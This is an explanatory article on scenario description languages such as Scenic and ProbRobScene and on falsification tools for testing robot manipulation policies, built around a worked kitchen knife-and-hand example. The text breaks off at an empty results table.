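# Scenario description languages and falsification tools for testing robot manipulation

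## What scenario languages and falsification are, and which robots they test

A scenario description language is a programming language for describing the situations in which a robot, a car or another machine has to work. The tester writes a short program that fixes some things (there is a counter, a drawer and a knife) and leaves others open within limits (the knife may lie anywhere on the counter, at any angle). A falsification tool uses this description to simulate the machine under one set of conditions after another, and reports any run that violates a stated requirement. Engineers developed both techniques mainly for cars, aircraft and other cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software). More recently, researchers have applied them to robot vacuum cleaners, arms that share a workspace with people, and humanoids that follow instructions in ordinary language.

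Scenario languages and falsification tools are attractive largely because trials on physical robots are expensive and hard to reproduce across laboratories, and some of the most important situations are too dangerous to stage. For example, testing how a robot arm behaves when someone reaches in front of a knife would put a real hand at risk.

### The testing loop

In an invented example, an arm at a kitchen counter is told to put a knife in a drawer, and a person reaches across the counter while it works. Four numbers vary between tests and completely describe each one: the two coordinates of the knife's position, its angle, and the moment the hand enters. The requirements are that the knife stays at least 0.15 m from the hand throughout and that the arm finishes within 20 seconds.

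Testing starts from the scenario program, which defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what happens in them. A scene is one fully specified arrangement of robot, objects and people at the start of a test. If there is a knife on the counter, for example, the scene includes its exact position and angle. Each draw from the program yields a scene and, in this example, a time when the hand appears.

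A simulator then loads the scene and runs the policy, the controller under test, which may be written by hand or learned from data by a neural network. In *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a study of failure prediction for a simulated Google robot, the policy receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state at each decision step, and outputs an action. The robot moves, the scene changes, and the next images show the change. A small error in the first second can therefore alter what the policy receives for the rest of the run, which is one reason it is hard to predict from the scene alone how a run will end.

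Next, a monitor scores the run. The score can be a simple pass or fail. In the pick-up task in *VoxelSBFL*, for example, the robot passes if it grasps the object and lifts it by at least 0.02 m for five consecutive simulation frames. Many falsification tools instead compute the margin by which the run met or missed the requirement. The literature calls this margin robustness, a narrower sense of the word than general reliability. The margin shows how close a passing run came to failing. If the blade never comes closer to the hand than 0.16 m, the run only just passes, and the next one might fail if the hand arrives slightly earlier.

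Finally, a search procedure picks the next scene, and the loop starts again. The search may draw at random or use the earlier scores to move towards conditions that look dangerous. Any run that violates the requirement is a counterexample, a concrete test case that someone can replay, inspect and try to fix. A run in which the blade passes 0.10 m from the hand is a counterexample even if the knife is safely in the drawer after 12 seconds.

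*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa et al., 2023) tested a simpler robot, the iRobot Create vacuum, running its default controller. A Scenic program generated a room with a dining table, chairs, a couch and a coffee table, and scattered toys on the floor. The study ran 25 simulations at each of six clutter levels, from 0 to 16 toys. The vacuum had to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. Its average margin fell as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys it missed the requirement in up to 11 of 25 runs (44%). The samples are small, but each failing run comes with a specific room in which a developer can watch the vacuum get stuck or waste time.

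### Vision-language-action models

Many of the policies now under test are vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as OpenVLA, π0 and Nvidia's GR00T, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In the usual design, a separate vision encoder compresses each image into a set of features and passes them to a language model, whose output is used to derive the movements. DoNews (2026), in *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略*, reported on NEO-VLA, which drops the separate encoder and feeds pixels directly into a backbone of two billion parameters, on the grounds that encoders lose the edges, depth and local geometry that a robot needs for fine work. NEO-VLA scored 95.3% on LIBERO, a standard suite of simulated manipulation tasks, and 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the conditions of those tasks by, for example, moving the camera or adding noise. It scored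 69.4% on randomised scenes from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. Because RoboTwin uses different tasks, the whole drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar scenes, but it does suggest that a score can depend heavily on the tasks and scenes the tester chooses.

A VLA model's code contains no rule about knives or hands that a tester could check. To learn what the model does in a given kitchen, the tester has to run it there or in a simulation of that kitchen.

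### How falsification differs from proof and from a success rate

Falsification searches for a single run in which a system violates its requirement, while formal verification tries to prove that no such run exists. In practice, the two require very different amounts of knowledge about the system.

One main way to prove a system safe is reachability analysis, which computes every state the system can reach and checks whether any of them is unsafe. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires knowledge of the system's dynamics and that the problem is undecidable in general (no algorithm can settle every case), so the method remains limited to fairly simple or specially constrained systems. Neural controllers show the same limitation, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and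 Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). Methods that pass whole sets of states through the network and the equations of motion have worked mostly on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. These are much simpler than an arm that steers by camera images in a cluttered kitchen.

Falsification requires much less. It treats the policy as a black box, needs only to run it and observe the outcome, and can stop at the first violation. As Manganaris and colleagues stress, though, a search that finds no violation guarantees nothing. After a thousand runs of the knife task without a violation, the next one could still fail. How much confidence those runs justify depends on how well the search covered the possibilities, which is not simple to determine. Detailed simulation also takes a lot of computing time, so Elimelech and colleagues judge a falsification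 method by how little simulation it needs to find a counterexample. Well-trained controllers rarely fail, so their counterexamples are harder to find.

Most robot learning papers report a benchmark success rate, the share of episodes that a policy completes over a fixed or randomly drawn set of test scenes. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) argue that such rates can understate risk because failures tend to be sparse and to cluster in regions of the space of scenes that random draws seldom reach. They tested four VLA models on picking up one of seven objects, such as a can, an eggplant or a sponge. They chose this task because earlier studies had found that the models did best at it, which should make failures harder to find. GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 64.4% of the scenes chosen by a baseline method and 34.7% of those chosen by the researchers' own method, which used each result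 to predict where the next failure was likely.

Both figures depend on how the scenes were chosen, so neither is the model's true reliability. The lower one comes from a method that searched for failures, so it partly reflects how well the method searched. The higher one depends on how the baseline spread objects over the table, and no one has shown that real tables look like that. A success rate measures how often a policy succeeds over a given set of scenes, while a falsifier searches for a specific scene in which it fails. A developer who wants to repair a policy usually has more use for the failing scene, though a buyer comparing two robots may well want the success rate.

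Both depend on the rule that judges each run, and such rules contain errors surprisingly often. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the hand-written success checkers for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and confirmed 61 distinct defects across 49 tasks. Forty of the defects made a checker accept a run that did not fulfil the instruction. One checker, for example, counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above. The other 21 defects made a checker reject a run that did fulfil the instruction. In one such case, a robot picked up two bottles as instructed, but the checker also required them to end up at the centre of the table. Rescoring the same recorded runs with repaired checkers changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's runs. A falsification tool with a faulty monitor has the same weakness,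 perhaps in a worse form, because a search for low scores will also favour cases where the scoring is wrong.

### Where the two techniques came from

Falsification and scenario languages developed separately. Falsification came from the study of hybrid systems, whose behaviour mixes continuous change with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on. Researchers in this field write requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. An early paper, *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2009), combined robot motion planning with model checking, a way of exploring a system's possible executions, and tested the combination on a robotic benchmark.

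*S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) laid out the falsification loop in the form still common today. It presented a toolbox for Matlab and Simulink, the software in which many engineers design control systems. A sampler generates an input signal, the simulator records how the system behaves, an analyser turns that record into a robustness score, and the sampler uses that score to choose the next input. If the tool finds no violation in the time allowed, it returns the run that came closest to one. The demonstration used a building of ten rooms that shared four heaters, where no room was to drop below its own limit, between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The tool could vary the starting temperatures between 17 and 18 degrees, along with one outside input signal whose curve it shaped through four points. It found a combination that scored −0.429, where a negative score means a violation.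 At the time, the only other public toolbox that computed such scores was Breach, which could not yet run this kind of search on arbitrary Simulink models.

Scenic, now the most widely used probabilistic language for scenario programs, was first developed to generate test and training images for neural networks that detect cars on the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scenic*, the extended account of the language first published in 2018 and 2019, that placing a dozen cars at random leaves many of them facing sideways or overlapping. Testers want random variation within a plausible situation, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic, and a Scenic program of about 20 lines can produce any number of such scenes. Scenic can describe anything from "a car on the road" to a car at exact coordinates, so a tester can start with a general scenario and narrow it down, or start with one known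 failure and generalize from it.

VerifAI combines scenario languages with falsification. The toolkit samples scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator, monitors a temporal-logic requirement and uses the results to guide later sampling. Fremont and colleagues report early industrial uses on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and on Apollo, a self-driving platform, which they tested in simulation and on a real track. Scenic is still actively used for driving. *ScenicRules* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for autonomous cars in which a single program gives ranges for quantities such as target speed and braking force.

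Combining scenario languages with falsification mattered particularly for robots. Older falsifiers vary the input signal directly, which works for a temperature or the speed of the car ahead, but not for camera images. Elimelech and colleagues explain that what an autonomous system senses depends on where it has moved, so one cannot make up a valid stream of images without simulating the whole run. They conclude that the falsifier should vary the environment and leave the simulator to generate the images. A scenario program describes such an environment.

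### What is harder about handling objects

Scenic originally treated the world as flat and reduced each object to a box seen from above. This does little harm on a road, but it rules out ordinary situations in a home. Vin and colleagues note that the earlier language could never place a robot vacuum under a table, or a chair tucked in under one, because the boxes overlap and the program would reject the scene as a collision. A knife in a drawer would be rejected for the same reason. Their version 3.0 introduced precise three-dimensional shapes to solve this problem.

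Contact also makes robot arms harder to test than cars. A car has normally failed if it touches another object, but an arm has to touch things to do its job, and the outcome can depend on how the simulator computes friction and pressure between the fingers and the object. Song and colleagues mention an audit that traced false contact effects in the RoboTwin benchmark to one constant in the physics engine. After the engine was repaired, success on tasks involving containers went up. Testers therefore have to check whether each counterexample reflects a failure by the robot or an error in the simulated physics.

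Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots differ most in how their requirements can be specified. Developers of self-driving cars can write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work, and the criteria for a good drive, such as reaching the destination and avoiding collisions, stay much the same. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification*, observe that a general-purpose robot has neither, because each instruction brings its own suitable surroundings and its own definition of success. In their example, bread can go on a plate but a plate cannot go on bread, so a generator that combines objects blindly will produce impossible tasks. The order of steps matters too, since the robot cannot put the plate in the microwave after closing the door. And when a plate with bread on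 it goes into the microwave, the bread is also inside, though no instruction mentioned it. A test tool has to keep track of all this, or it will count an impossible task as a robot failure. Li and colleagues designed their method to do so, and it found a variety of failures when they tested it on GR00T controlling a simulated humanoid at a table.

Some requirements carry over from one instruction to the next. The 0.15 m between knife and hand would also make sense if the robot were told to wash the knife. But such requirements involve people, who vary in ways that are hard to enumerate. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, studied a workplace that a human worker shares with a robot arm and a mobile robot. Critical hazards can stay hidden if the simulated worker only follows the prescribed procedure,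 but simulating everything a worker might do is infeasible. They therefore searched over worker behaviours within the limits of the workflow, ranked them by how far they departed from the expected routine, and used a risk measure to steer the search towards dangerous ones.

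## Writing the test conditions as a Scenic program

Testers must write down which arrangements of knife and hand are possible before they can search for dangerous ones. Fremont and colleagues point out that a Scenic program written to do this also acts as a specification, because it defines the range of environments in which the system should work correctly with high probability.

Scenic's syntax extends Python, and the language is still maintained, with a release on PyPI dated 7 May 2026. *ProbRobScene* (2020) is a related language designed for scenes around a robot arm.

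### The knife task as a program

The program below describes the kitchen test in Scenic 3 syntax. Lengths are in metres. The x axis runs from left to right along the counter, y runs from front to back, and z is height above the floor.

```
model kitchen
class Knife:
    shape: MeshShape.fromFile(localPath("knife.obj"), dimensions=(0.03, 0.29, 0.02))
behavior ReachFor(target, delay):
    do Rest() for delay seconds
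    while (distance from self to target) > 0.1:
        take MoveToward(target, 0.5)
counter = new Counter at (0, 0, 0.45)
drawer = new Drawer at (0.4, -0.5, 0.75)
cup = new Cup at (0, -0.05, 1), on counter
ego = new Arm at (0, 0.2, 1), on counter
knife = new Knife at (Range(-0.7, 0.7), Range(-0.15, 0.1), 1), on counter, facing Range(0, 360) deg
hand = new Hand at (0, -0.7, 1), with behavior ReachFor(cup, Range(2, 12))
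require abs(knife.position.x) > 0.35
record (distance from knife to hand) as gap
terminate after 20 seconds
```

Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the first line loads a made-up library for this example, which defines the counter, drawer, cup, arm and hand, and how a hand rests and moves. A real test also needs an interface that passes each scene to a simulator, and such interfaces are fairly new for robot arms. *Robot Manipulation with Scenic-RoboSuite* (Mandi, 2025) reported that a simulated arm driven from Scenic could grasp and lift objects, though not consistently from run to run.

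The `class` lines define a type of object. The knife's shape comes from a mesh file, which represents a surface as many small triangles. The dimensions make the knife 3 cm wide, 29 cm long and 2 cm thick. Sizes are worth checking because Scenic's default object is one metre wide, long and high, according to its *Syntax Guide*.

The `behavior` block scripts the hand's motion. The hand stays still for `delay` seconds, then moves towards its target at half a metre per second until its centre is within 0.1 m of the target's centre. The script then ends, and the hand stays where it is.

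Each `new` creates one object. The counter top is 0.9 m above the floor, an open drawer juts out in front of it on the right, a cup stands in the middle, and the arm stands behind the cup. The name `ego` marks the reference object of the test, here the robot arm. The arm has no behaviour in the program because the policy under test controls it.

The knife's line contains three of the four varying numbers: the knife's x position, y position and angle. `Range` makes every value between its two limits equally likely. The y range stops 0.15 m short of the counter's front edge, slightly more than half the knife's length, so the blade never hangs over. The fourth number, the delay before the hand moves, is in the hand's line. The hand starts in the air in front of the counter, directly opposite the cup.

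The `require` line removes tests that would be unfair to the robot. The hand travels along the centre line of the counter (x = 0). If the knife lay there, the person would reach over it and break the 0.15 m rule before the robot had done anything. The 0.35 m limit leaves room for half the knife (up to 0.15 m), half the hand (0.05 m) and the required 0.15 m gap.

The last two lines record the distance between the knife and the hand at every time step, for scoring, and end the run when the robot's 20 seconds are over. `distance` measures from centre to centre, so the tip of the blade may already be touching the hand when the recorded value is 0.19 m. A monitor for the 0.15 m rule would have to measure from the blade.

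### How Scenic combines the parts of a description

In Scenic, phrases such as `at`, `on` and `facing` are called specifiers. Each one computes some of an object's properties, often from other properties. For example, `left of cup by 0.1` sets the new object's position, but the object's width must be known first because the gap runs from edge to edge. Fremont and colleagues note that in an ordinary programming language, the programmer would have to work out the width, pass it along by hand, and write a separate function for each combination of details. In Scenic, the tester can list the specifiers in any order.

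Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* describes how the language resolves specifiers. A specifier sets each property at a certain priority, with 1 the highest. Two specifiers that set the same property at the same priority cause an error. For example, `new Knife at (0, 0, 1), left of cup` fails because both specifiers set the position at priority 1. If the priorities differ, Scenic uses the value with the higher priority. It uses the class defaults for properties that no specifier sets. Scenic then works out which specifiers depend on others, reports an error if the dependencies are circular, and evaluates each specifier after those it depends on.

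In the knife's line, `at` supplies a point 1 m above the floor. `on` projects that point down onto the counter top, and is the only specifier that can modify a position another specifier has set. It also makes the surface the reference for the knife's angles. `facing` then turns the knife. Writing `facing` first would give the same result.

When two phrases imply different orientations, Scenic uses the one with the lower priority number. In an example from Vin and colleagues, a program places a chair below a tilted cube and on the floor. `below` would tilt the chair like the cube at priority 3, but `on` aligns it with the floor at priority 2, so the chair stands upright.

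### What Scenic 3 added for robots

Much of this depends on Scenic 3. Earlier versions described an object's orientation with a single angle, its compass heading. Version 3 uses three angles (yaw, pitch and roll), so a program can describe a knife leaning against a bowl. It also checks collisions using the exact meshes and lets the tester place objects on surfaces or inside volumes.

In Scenic, `on` puts the base of an object on a surface, while `in` puts its centre somewhere inside a region, so a knife placed `in` a drawer may stick out through the side. `contained in` requires the whole knife to fit.

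Scenic 3 also changed how visibility works, which affects any policy that uses camera images. Scenic 2 ignored objects that blocked the view, while Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer and can detect that a toaster hides the knife. According to Scenic's release notes, objects also no longer have to be visible from the ego by default. An old program run in version 3 may therefore start to produce scenes with hidden objects, which are probably worth testing for a kitchen robot.

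The other large addition is temporal requirements, which relate events at different moments of a run. Scenic 2 could require that something hold always or eventually, but requiring events to happen in a certain order took a hand-written monitor, which was eight lines long in one example about cars at an intersection. Scenic 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, so the tester can write "until". Vin and colleagues used a temporal requirement to generate images for a self-driving car. In these images, buildings hide a crossing car until it is less than 75 m away. A kitchen tester could write `require (not ego can see hand) until knife.position.z > 0.95` to keep only the runs in which the hand stays out of the robot's sight until the knife is off the counter.

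The robot-vacuum study by Vin and colleagues relied on the new geometry. The dining table varied in width and length, with three chairs tucked in around it and a fourth lying on its side. The gaps around the coffee table were also random and roughly as wide as the vacuum. The toys were small boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres, plus one stack of three boxes as a taller obstacle. The vacuum started at a random spot, and the program added noise to the position and angle of the furniture.

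In signal temporal logic, the cleaning requirement is F[0,300](coverage > 1/3), where F means "at some moment" and the square brackets give the time window in seconds. Some sampled scenes had a toy under the dining table or the vacuum under the coffee table, arrangements that the older language could not have produced.

### What distribution a program defines

Fremont and colleagues define the meaning of a program by considering every way it could run. Each `Range` makes a random choice, so each possible run has a probability. Scenic discards the runs that break a `require` statement and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again add up to one. If p(s) is the probability density of scene s without the requirement R, and P(R) is the share of draws that satisfy R, then the program's distribution is

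p(s | R) = p(s) / P(R) if s satisfies R, and 0 otherwise.

Without its `require` line, the knife program places the knife uniformly at random in a rectangle 1.4 m wide and 0.25 m deep. The requirement excludes the middle half of the width, leaving two strips, each 0.35 m wide, in which every position is twice as likely as before. Scenic also applies some requirements automatically, such as that objects must not overlap.

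A requirement can also change the distribution of a quantity that isn't named in it. Suppose the tester replaces the 0.35 m limit with an exact check that the resting blade is at least 0.15 m from the hand's path. Some knives nearer the middle now pass, but only at certain angles. A knife 0.25 m from the centre line, for example, has to lie within about 14 degrees of the front-to-back direction. The program still contains `Range(0, 360) deg`, but the angles in the accepted scenes are no longer uniform. It's worth plotting a few hundred accepted scenes before trusting a complicated program.

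Scenic also has soft requirements, such as `require[0.8] knife.position.x < 0`, which puts the knife to the left of the cup in at least 80% of scenes. Fremont and colleagues define this to mean that Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.8 and ignores it otherwise. If the knife is on the left in 50 of 100 draws, Scenic keeps all 50 of those and, on average, 10 of the other 50, so the knife is on the left in about 50 of 60 scenes, or 83%. A tester who needs exactly 80% can use a weighted choice instead.

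Two other rules can surprise a newcomer. A variable assigned a random value keeps that value wherever the program reuses it, so a knife and a fork that share the variable `angle = Range(0, 360) deg` will always be parallel. And outside behaviours, `if` statements and loops can't depend on random values, which makes sampling more efficient. The tester can't write "if the knife is on the left, put the cup on the right" as an `if`, but can express it as a requirement on the two positions.

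For tests that unfold over time, a program defines the starting scene and a rule by which people and other agents choose their actions, based on everything that has happened so far. Their paths also depend on the simulated physics and the policy under test, so a temporal requirement selects runs partly by what the robot did. If a tester writes the safety rule into the program as `require always (distance from knife to hand) > 0.15`, Scenic will reject every simulation in which the knife comes too close and draw another, so the tester will see only successes. The safety rule belongs in the monitor, because `require` describes which tests to run.

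A similar problem can affect comparisons between policies. If a program keeps only runs in which the knife and the hand eventually come within half a metre of each other, a cautious policy that waits for the hand to leave will produce few such runs, and those will be its worst. The same program would test a less careful policy on a different and perhaps easier set of scenes.

### Making people and other robots act

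Behaviours run alongside the simulation. As Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* describes, each behaviour runs until it reaches a `take`, which specifies an action, or a `wait`, which specifies none. Scenic sends all the actions to the simulator, which advances by one time step and returns the new positions. The behaviours then continue, so a simulated person can respond to the robot.

*Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a test much like the knife task. In a simulated home, the four-legged robot Spot had to pick up a box from a bed while a woman, controlled by a Scenic behaviour, reached into the area around the box. Spot then had to take the box to her in the living room without hitting a second robot walking back and forth outside. In some runs Spot never left for the living room because its navigation software could not plan a path, a different kind of failure from the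 near-collisions the scenario was built around.

The knife program starts the hand based on elapsed time, which favours fast policies. If a policy puts the knife away in five seconds, the hand will start moving in time to meet it in only three runs out of ten. Starting the hand on an event instead, with `do Rest() until knife.position.z > 0.95`, avoids this. The hand then waits until the robot has lifted the knife about 4 cm, so every policy that gets that far has to deal with the hand while holding the knife.

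A simulated person who is too cautious can hide the robot's mistakes. Scenic's `try` and `interrupt` statements suspend one behaviour when a condition becomes true and run another in its place. A tester could use them to make the hand pull back whenever the knife comes within 0.3 m. Many real people would do that, but a policy that swings the blade straight at the hand might then pass every test because the hand always moves away. A distracted person who never looks at the robot gives a stricter test, and a program can include both kinds of person.

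Scenic draws a random value once per run if it is written at the start of a behaviour, but at every time step if it is written inside the loop. If the tester puts the hand's speed inside the loop to get both slow and fast people, the hand will jitter between speeds and arrive at about the average time in every run. Scenic also draws values inside a behaviour during the simulation, so they aren't part of the scene. In the knife program the delay is outside the behaviour, so Scenic fixes it together with the knife's position.

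### Choosing what to vary and by how much

The knife program fixes the lighting, the cup, the drawer and the route of the hand, so no search over it will find a policy that drops the knife only when a bright lamp glints on the blade. Varying everything, however, makes the search much larger. If the tester divides each of the four ranges into ten steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and with eight ranges there are 100 million. It also becomes harder to tell which condition caused a failure. Vin and colleagues dealt with this by randomising the furniture but holding the number of toys constant within each batch of 25 runs, so they could link the vacuum's decline to clutter.

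LIBERO-Infinity, a 2026 tool by Elmaaroufi, Zaharia, Seshia and a co-author, illustrates these choices for VLA models. It automatically turns tasks from the LIBERO benchmark into Scenic 3 programs and can vary eight aspects of a task.

| What varies | Range or choices | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Object position | Uniform over the reachable workspace | Objects more than 0.10 m apart |
| Object appearance | 34 pools of alternative models | The task file is rewritten to match |
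| Camera | Up to 0.10 m and 15 degrees either way | None listed |
| Lighting | Intensity from 0.4 to 2.0 | None listed |
| Table surface | A named or random texture | None listed |
| Extra objects | 1 to 5 | Clear of the task objects |
| Walls and floor | 35 textures | None listed |
| Doors, drawers, stoves | A range for each type | The goal must stay reachable |

The tester can combine these freely. The "combined" preset varies only the position and appearance of objects, while "full" varies all eight. Two teams could therefore test the same policy on the same task with the same tool and report quite different success rates.

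The limits of each range need as much thought as the choice of what to vary. In the knife task, the danger comes mostly from knives that start on the left side of the counter, because the drawer is on the right and the robot has to carry them across the path of the hand. A tester who thinks people keep knives near the knife drawer might narrow the range to the right-hand strip, `Range(0.35, 0.7)`. Every scene would look sensible, but the robot might pass a thousand runs without ever having to carry the blade past the hand. Narrow limits on time have the same effect, because if the arm usually finishes in 12 seconds, a hand that never moves before the 13th second will rarely meet it.

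Constraints that keep scenes tidy can exclude ordinary arrangements of objects. LIBERO-Infinity requires objects to be more than 0.10 m apart, which prevents collisions and leaves room for the gripper, but this excludes scenes found in many kitchens, such as a knife lying right against a chopping board.

Limits that are too wide mostly waste simulation time, but they can produce false alarms too. With a delay of `Range(0, 60)`, two-thirds of the runs would end before the hand moved. If the knife could lie anywhere in the room, the arm would often fail only because it couldn't reach the knife. If all three of the knife's angles were random, some tests would begin with the knife balanced on its tip, which wouldn't happen in a home. The knife would fall over as soon as the simulation started, and the search might report whatever happened next as a failure of the robot.

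Scenic's `mutate` statement can cause the same trouble. It adds random noise to an existing scene, which is convenient for exploring scenes similar to a known failure. But the default noise has a standard deviation of one metre in each horizontal direction, which is reasonable for a car but far too much for a knife. Scenic adds the noise after placing the knife on the counter, so the knife would often start in mid-air beside the counter. `mutate knife by 0.05` reduces the standard deviation to 5 cm, but it also reduces the angle noise from 5 degrees to a quarter of a degree. To get 5 cm and 5 degrees together, the tester has to set the two separately.

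A good range usually spans the point where the task turns from easy to hard. In the vacuum study, for example, the robot would fit through some of the gaps beside the coffee table but not others. A trial search can help locate this point. Torfah and colleagues tested a learned controller for a Franka arm that had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. The controller had the most trouble with targets just beyond the obstacle, which a program that placed targets only on the near side would have missed.

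The last choice is how likely each value should be. A uniform distribution is easy to defend when there is no data on where people leave their knives, and it spreads tests across the whole range. A realistic distribution concentrates tests on the conditions that occur most often in use. Fremont and colleagues used one for the car colours in their simulated traffic, based on real-world statistics.

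The choice of distribution can change a reported failure rate several times over. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs when the knife starts on the left and in 0.1% when it starts on the right. The knife program uses both sides equally, so it would give a failure rate of about 5%. If people leave the knife on the left only one time in ten, the rate in real kitchens would be about 1.1%. Only the second figure estimates how often the robot would fail in use, and calculating it requires knowing how often people leave the knife on each side. A tester who records results separately for each side can apply those weights later without running new simulations. If the program had instead used realistic frequencies from the start, there might be too few runs with the knife on the left to reveal the problem. Uniform draws over a plausible range are therefore usually better for finding failures.

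The same caution applies to the statement in LIBERO-Infinity's documentation that the success rate converges to a true population statistic with enough scenes. This is correct, but the population is the set of scenes that the program generates. With 200 scenes, a success rate near 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which accounts only for random variation in which scenes are sampled.

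Fresh random draws also add noise when comparing policies, because one policy may get easier scenes. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) avoids this with a fixed set of tests, prepared before any of its six main policies were run. The set contains ten versions of each kind of disturbance at each level of severity, each paired with a particular starting state, so all the policies faced identical conditions. Scenic 3 can support the same design because it can save sampled scenes and reload them. A tester could draw 200 kitchens once and use them to test every policy. A fixed set becomes less useful once developers start tuning their policies to it, but the tester can then draw a new set from the same program.

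## Generating valid scenes and loading them into a robot simulator

The knife program discards about half of its draws because its `require` line rules out the middle half of the counter. That much waste hardly matters, but with tighter conditions and more objects, a sampler may discard thousands of scenes for each one it keeps. Even a scene that meets every condition can go wrong once a simulator loads it.

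### Why drawing at random breaks down

Scenic uses rejection sampling, which discards invalid draws and tries again. As Scenic's *Scene Generation* explains, this method can handle requirements of any complexity but may need many attempts. If a fraction p of the draws is valid, each scene takes 1/p draws on average. Contradictory requirements would make the sampler run forever, so Scenic gives up after 2,000 draws by default.

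The fraction of randomly sampled scenes that are valid shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. If a cup may occupy only the middle tenth of its range along each axis, one random position in 100 qualifies in two dimensions, but only one in 1,000 does in three. If a second object has to meet an equally strict condition, only one draw in a million gives a valid scene. Placing an object on a surface is harder still, because a table top has no thickness and a height drawn at random will practically never match it. The sampler has to allow some tolerance or take the height directly from the table.

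Scenic selects which soft requirements to enforce before it starts sampling, and keeps that selection through every rejection until it finds a valid scene. In the earlier `require[0.8]` example, the knife is therefore on the left in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of scenes, not the 83% implied by the language's formal definition.

### Computing the valid region in advance

*ProbRobScene* avoids most rejections by computing the region where an object can go and sampling positions only from there. It translates each relation in the program into a region of allowed positions. "Ahead of the table" allows every point on one side of the plane through the table's front face (a half-space). "On the table" allows the rectangle formed by the table's top. "Aligned with the cup along z" allows the horizontal plane at the cup's height. If an object has several relations, such as a cube that is on the floor and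 ahead of the table, its position must lie where their regions overlap.

Half-spaces make these combinations easy to compute. Any flat-sided shape without dents or holes is an intersection of half-spaces, each defined by one linear inequality. A list of these inequalities, Ax ≤ b, describes the shape. Here x is a position, each row of A gives the direction one face points, and the matching entry of b gives how far out that face lies. The sampler intersects two shapes by merging their lists.

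For example, take a tray 0.4 m wide and 0.3 m deep, with positions measured from its centre. A point lies within the tray if

x ≤ 0.2, −x ≤ 0.2, y ≤ 0.15 and −y ≤ 0.15.

Now put a cube with sides of 0.1 m in the tray. The relation `on` applies these limits only to the cube's centre, so up to half the cube could hang over the edge. `completely on` requires the whole cube to fit. The sampler achieves this by erosion, which moves each face of the region inwards by the distance that the object extends towards it. In symbols, the limit bᵢ becomes bᵢ − eᵢ, where eᵢ is the largest value of Aᵢ · v over all points v of the object, measured from the object's centre. A cube parallel to the tray extends 0.05 m in each direction, which gives

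x ≤ 0.15, −x ≤ 0.15, y ≤ 0.10 and −y ≤ 0.10.

The cube's centre can therefore lie anywhere in a 0.3 by 0.2 m region, half the area of the tray. If the cube must also be at least 0.05 m to the right of the tray's centre, the sampler adds the constraint −x ≤ −0.05, and the region shrinks to 0.1 by 0.2 m.

The region where the cube's centre can lie depends on the cube's angle. At 45 degrees the cube extends 0.071 m from its centre towards each side, which leaves a region of about 0.259 by 0.159 m. A sampler that draws the angle first and then a position that fits makes every angle equally likely. Rejection sampling favours angles that leave more room, so it would produce a parallel cube almost one and a half times as often as one at 45 degrees. Neither method is wrong, but two tools could generate scenes with different distributions of angles from what looks like the same description.

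Drawing a random point from a rectangle is easy, but several relations together can produce an irregular solid, such as a tilted box with two corners cut off. For these, *ProbRobScene* uses hit-and-run sampling. The algorithm starts at any point inside the region, picks a random direction, and follows the line both ways until it meets the boundary. It then moves to a random point on that stretch of line and repeats. In the tray, suppose it starts at the centre and picks the direction (0.6, 0.8). The line leaves the region after 0.125 m either way, where y reaches 0.10 or −0.10. If the algorithm moves 0.05 m along the line, the next point is (0.03, 0.04).

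Every point falls inside the region, so the algorithm rejects none. The first few points depend on where it started, but after enough steps every part of the region becomes equally likely. The number of steps needed grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, which is manageable for a position in three-dimensional space.

Collisions are the main problem the method leaves unsolved. Suppose an identical cube already stands in the middle of the tray, parallel to its sides. The new cube fits only at the far left or far right, so its centre must lie in one of two separate strips, each 0.05 by 0.2 m. An intersection of half-spaces is always a single connected region, so no list of linear inequalities can describe both strips. The sampler has to draw from the full region and reject collisions, which here means rejecting about two draws out of three. In a full cutlery drawer, the sampler could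 again spend most of its time on rejected draws.

### What the sampled scenes revealed

The study that introduced the language tested a handover between two Franka Panda arms on either side of a table. Each arm had a tray within reach, and a camera pointed down from the ceiling. The arms had to move a cube from the left tray to the right one.

Plain rejection sampling discarded an average of 212.85 scenes for each valid one, so about 0.47% of its draws were valid. On average, 107.95 of the rejected scenes broke a relation between objects, 98.45 contained a collision and 6.45 had an object that did not fit where it belonged. The half-space sampler rejected no scenes, even for collisions, presumably because the few objects have plenty of room once each is in its assigned place. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the sampler would perform on crowded scenes.

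A computer can easily discard 213 simple scenes, but the number of draws needed multiplies with each independently arranged table. With two such tables in a scene, only about one draw in 46,000 would be valid, and a plain rejection sampler limited to 2,000 draws would fail to find a valid scene about 96% of the time.

The researchers ran a hand-written controller in 100 of the generated scenes. The controller located the cube in the camera image, planned a path to a point just above the cube, and followed that path without correcting it on the way. The left arm dropped the cube within reach of the right arm, which repeated the procedure.

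| Result | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
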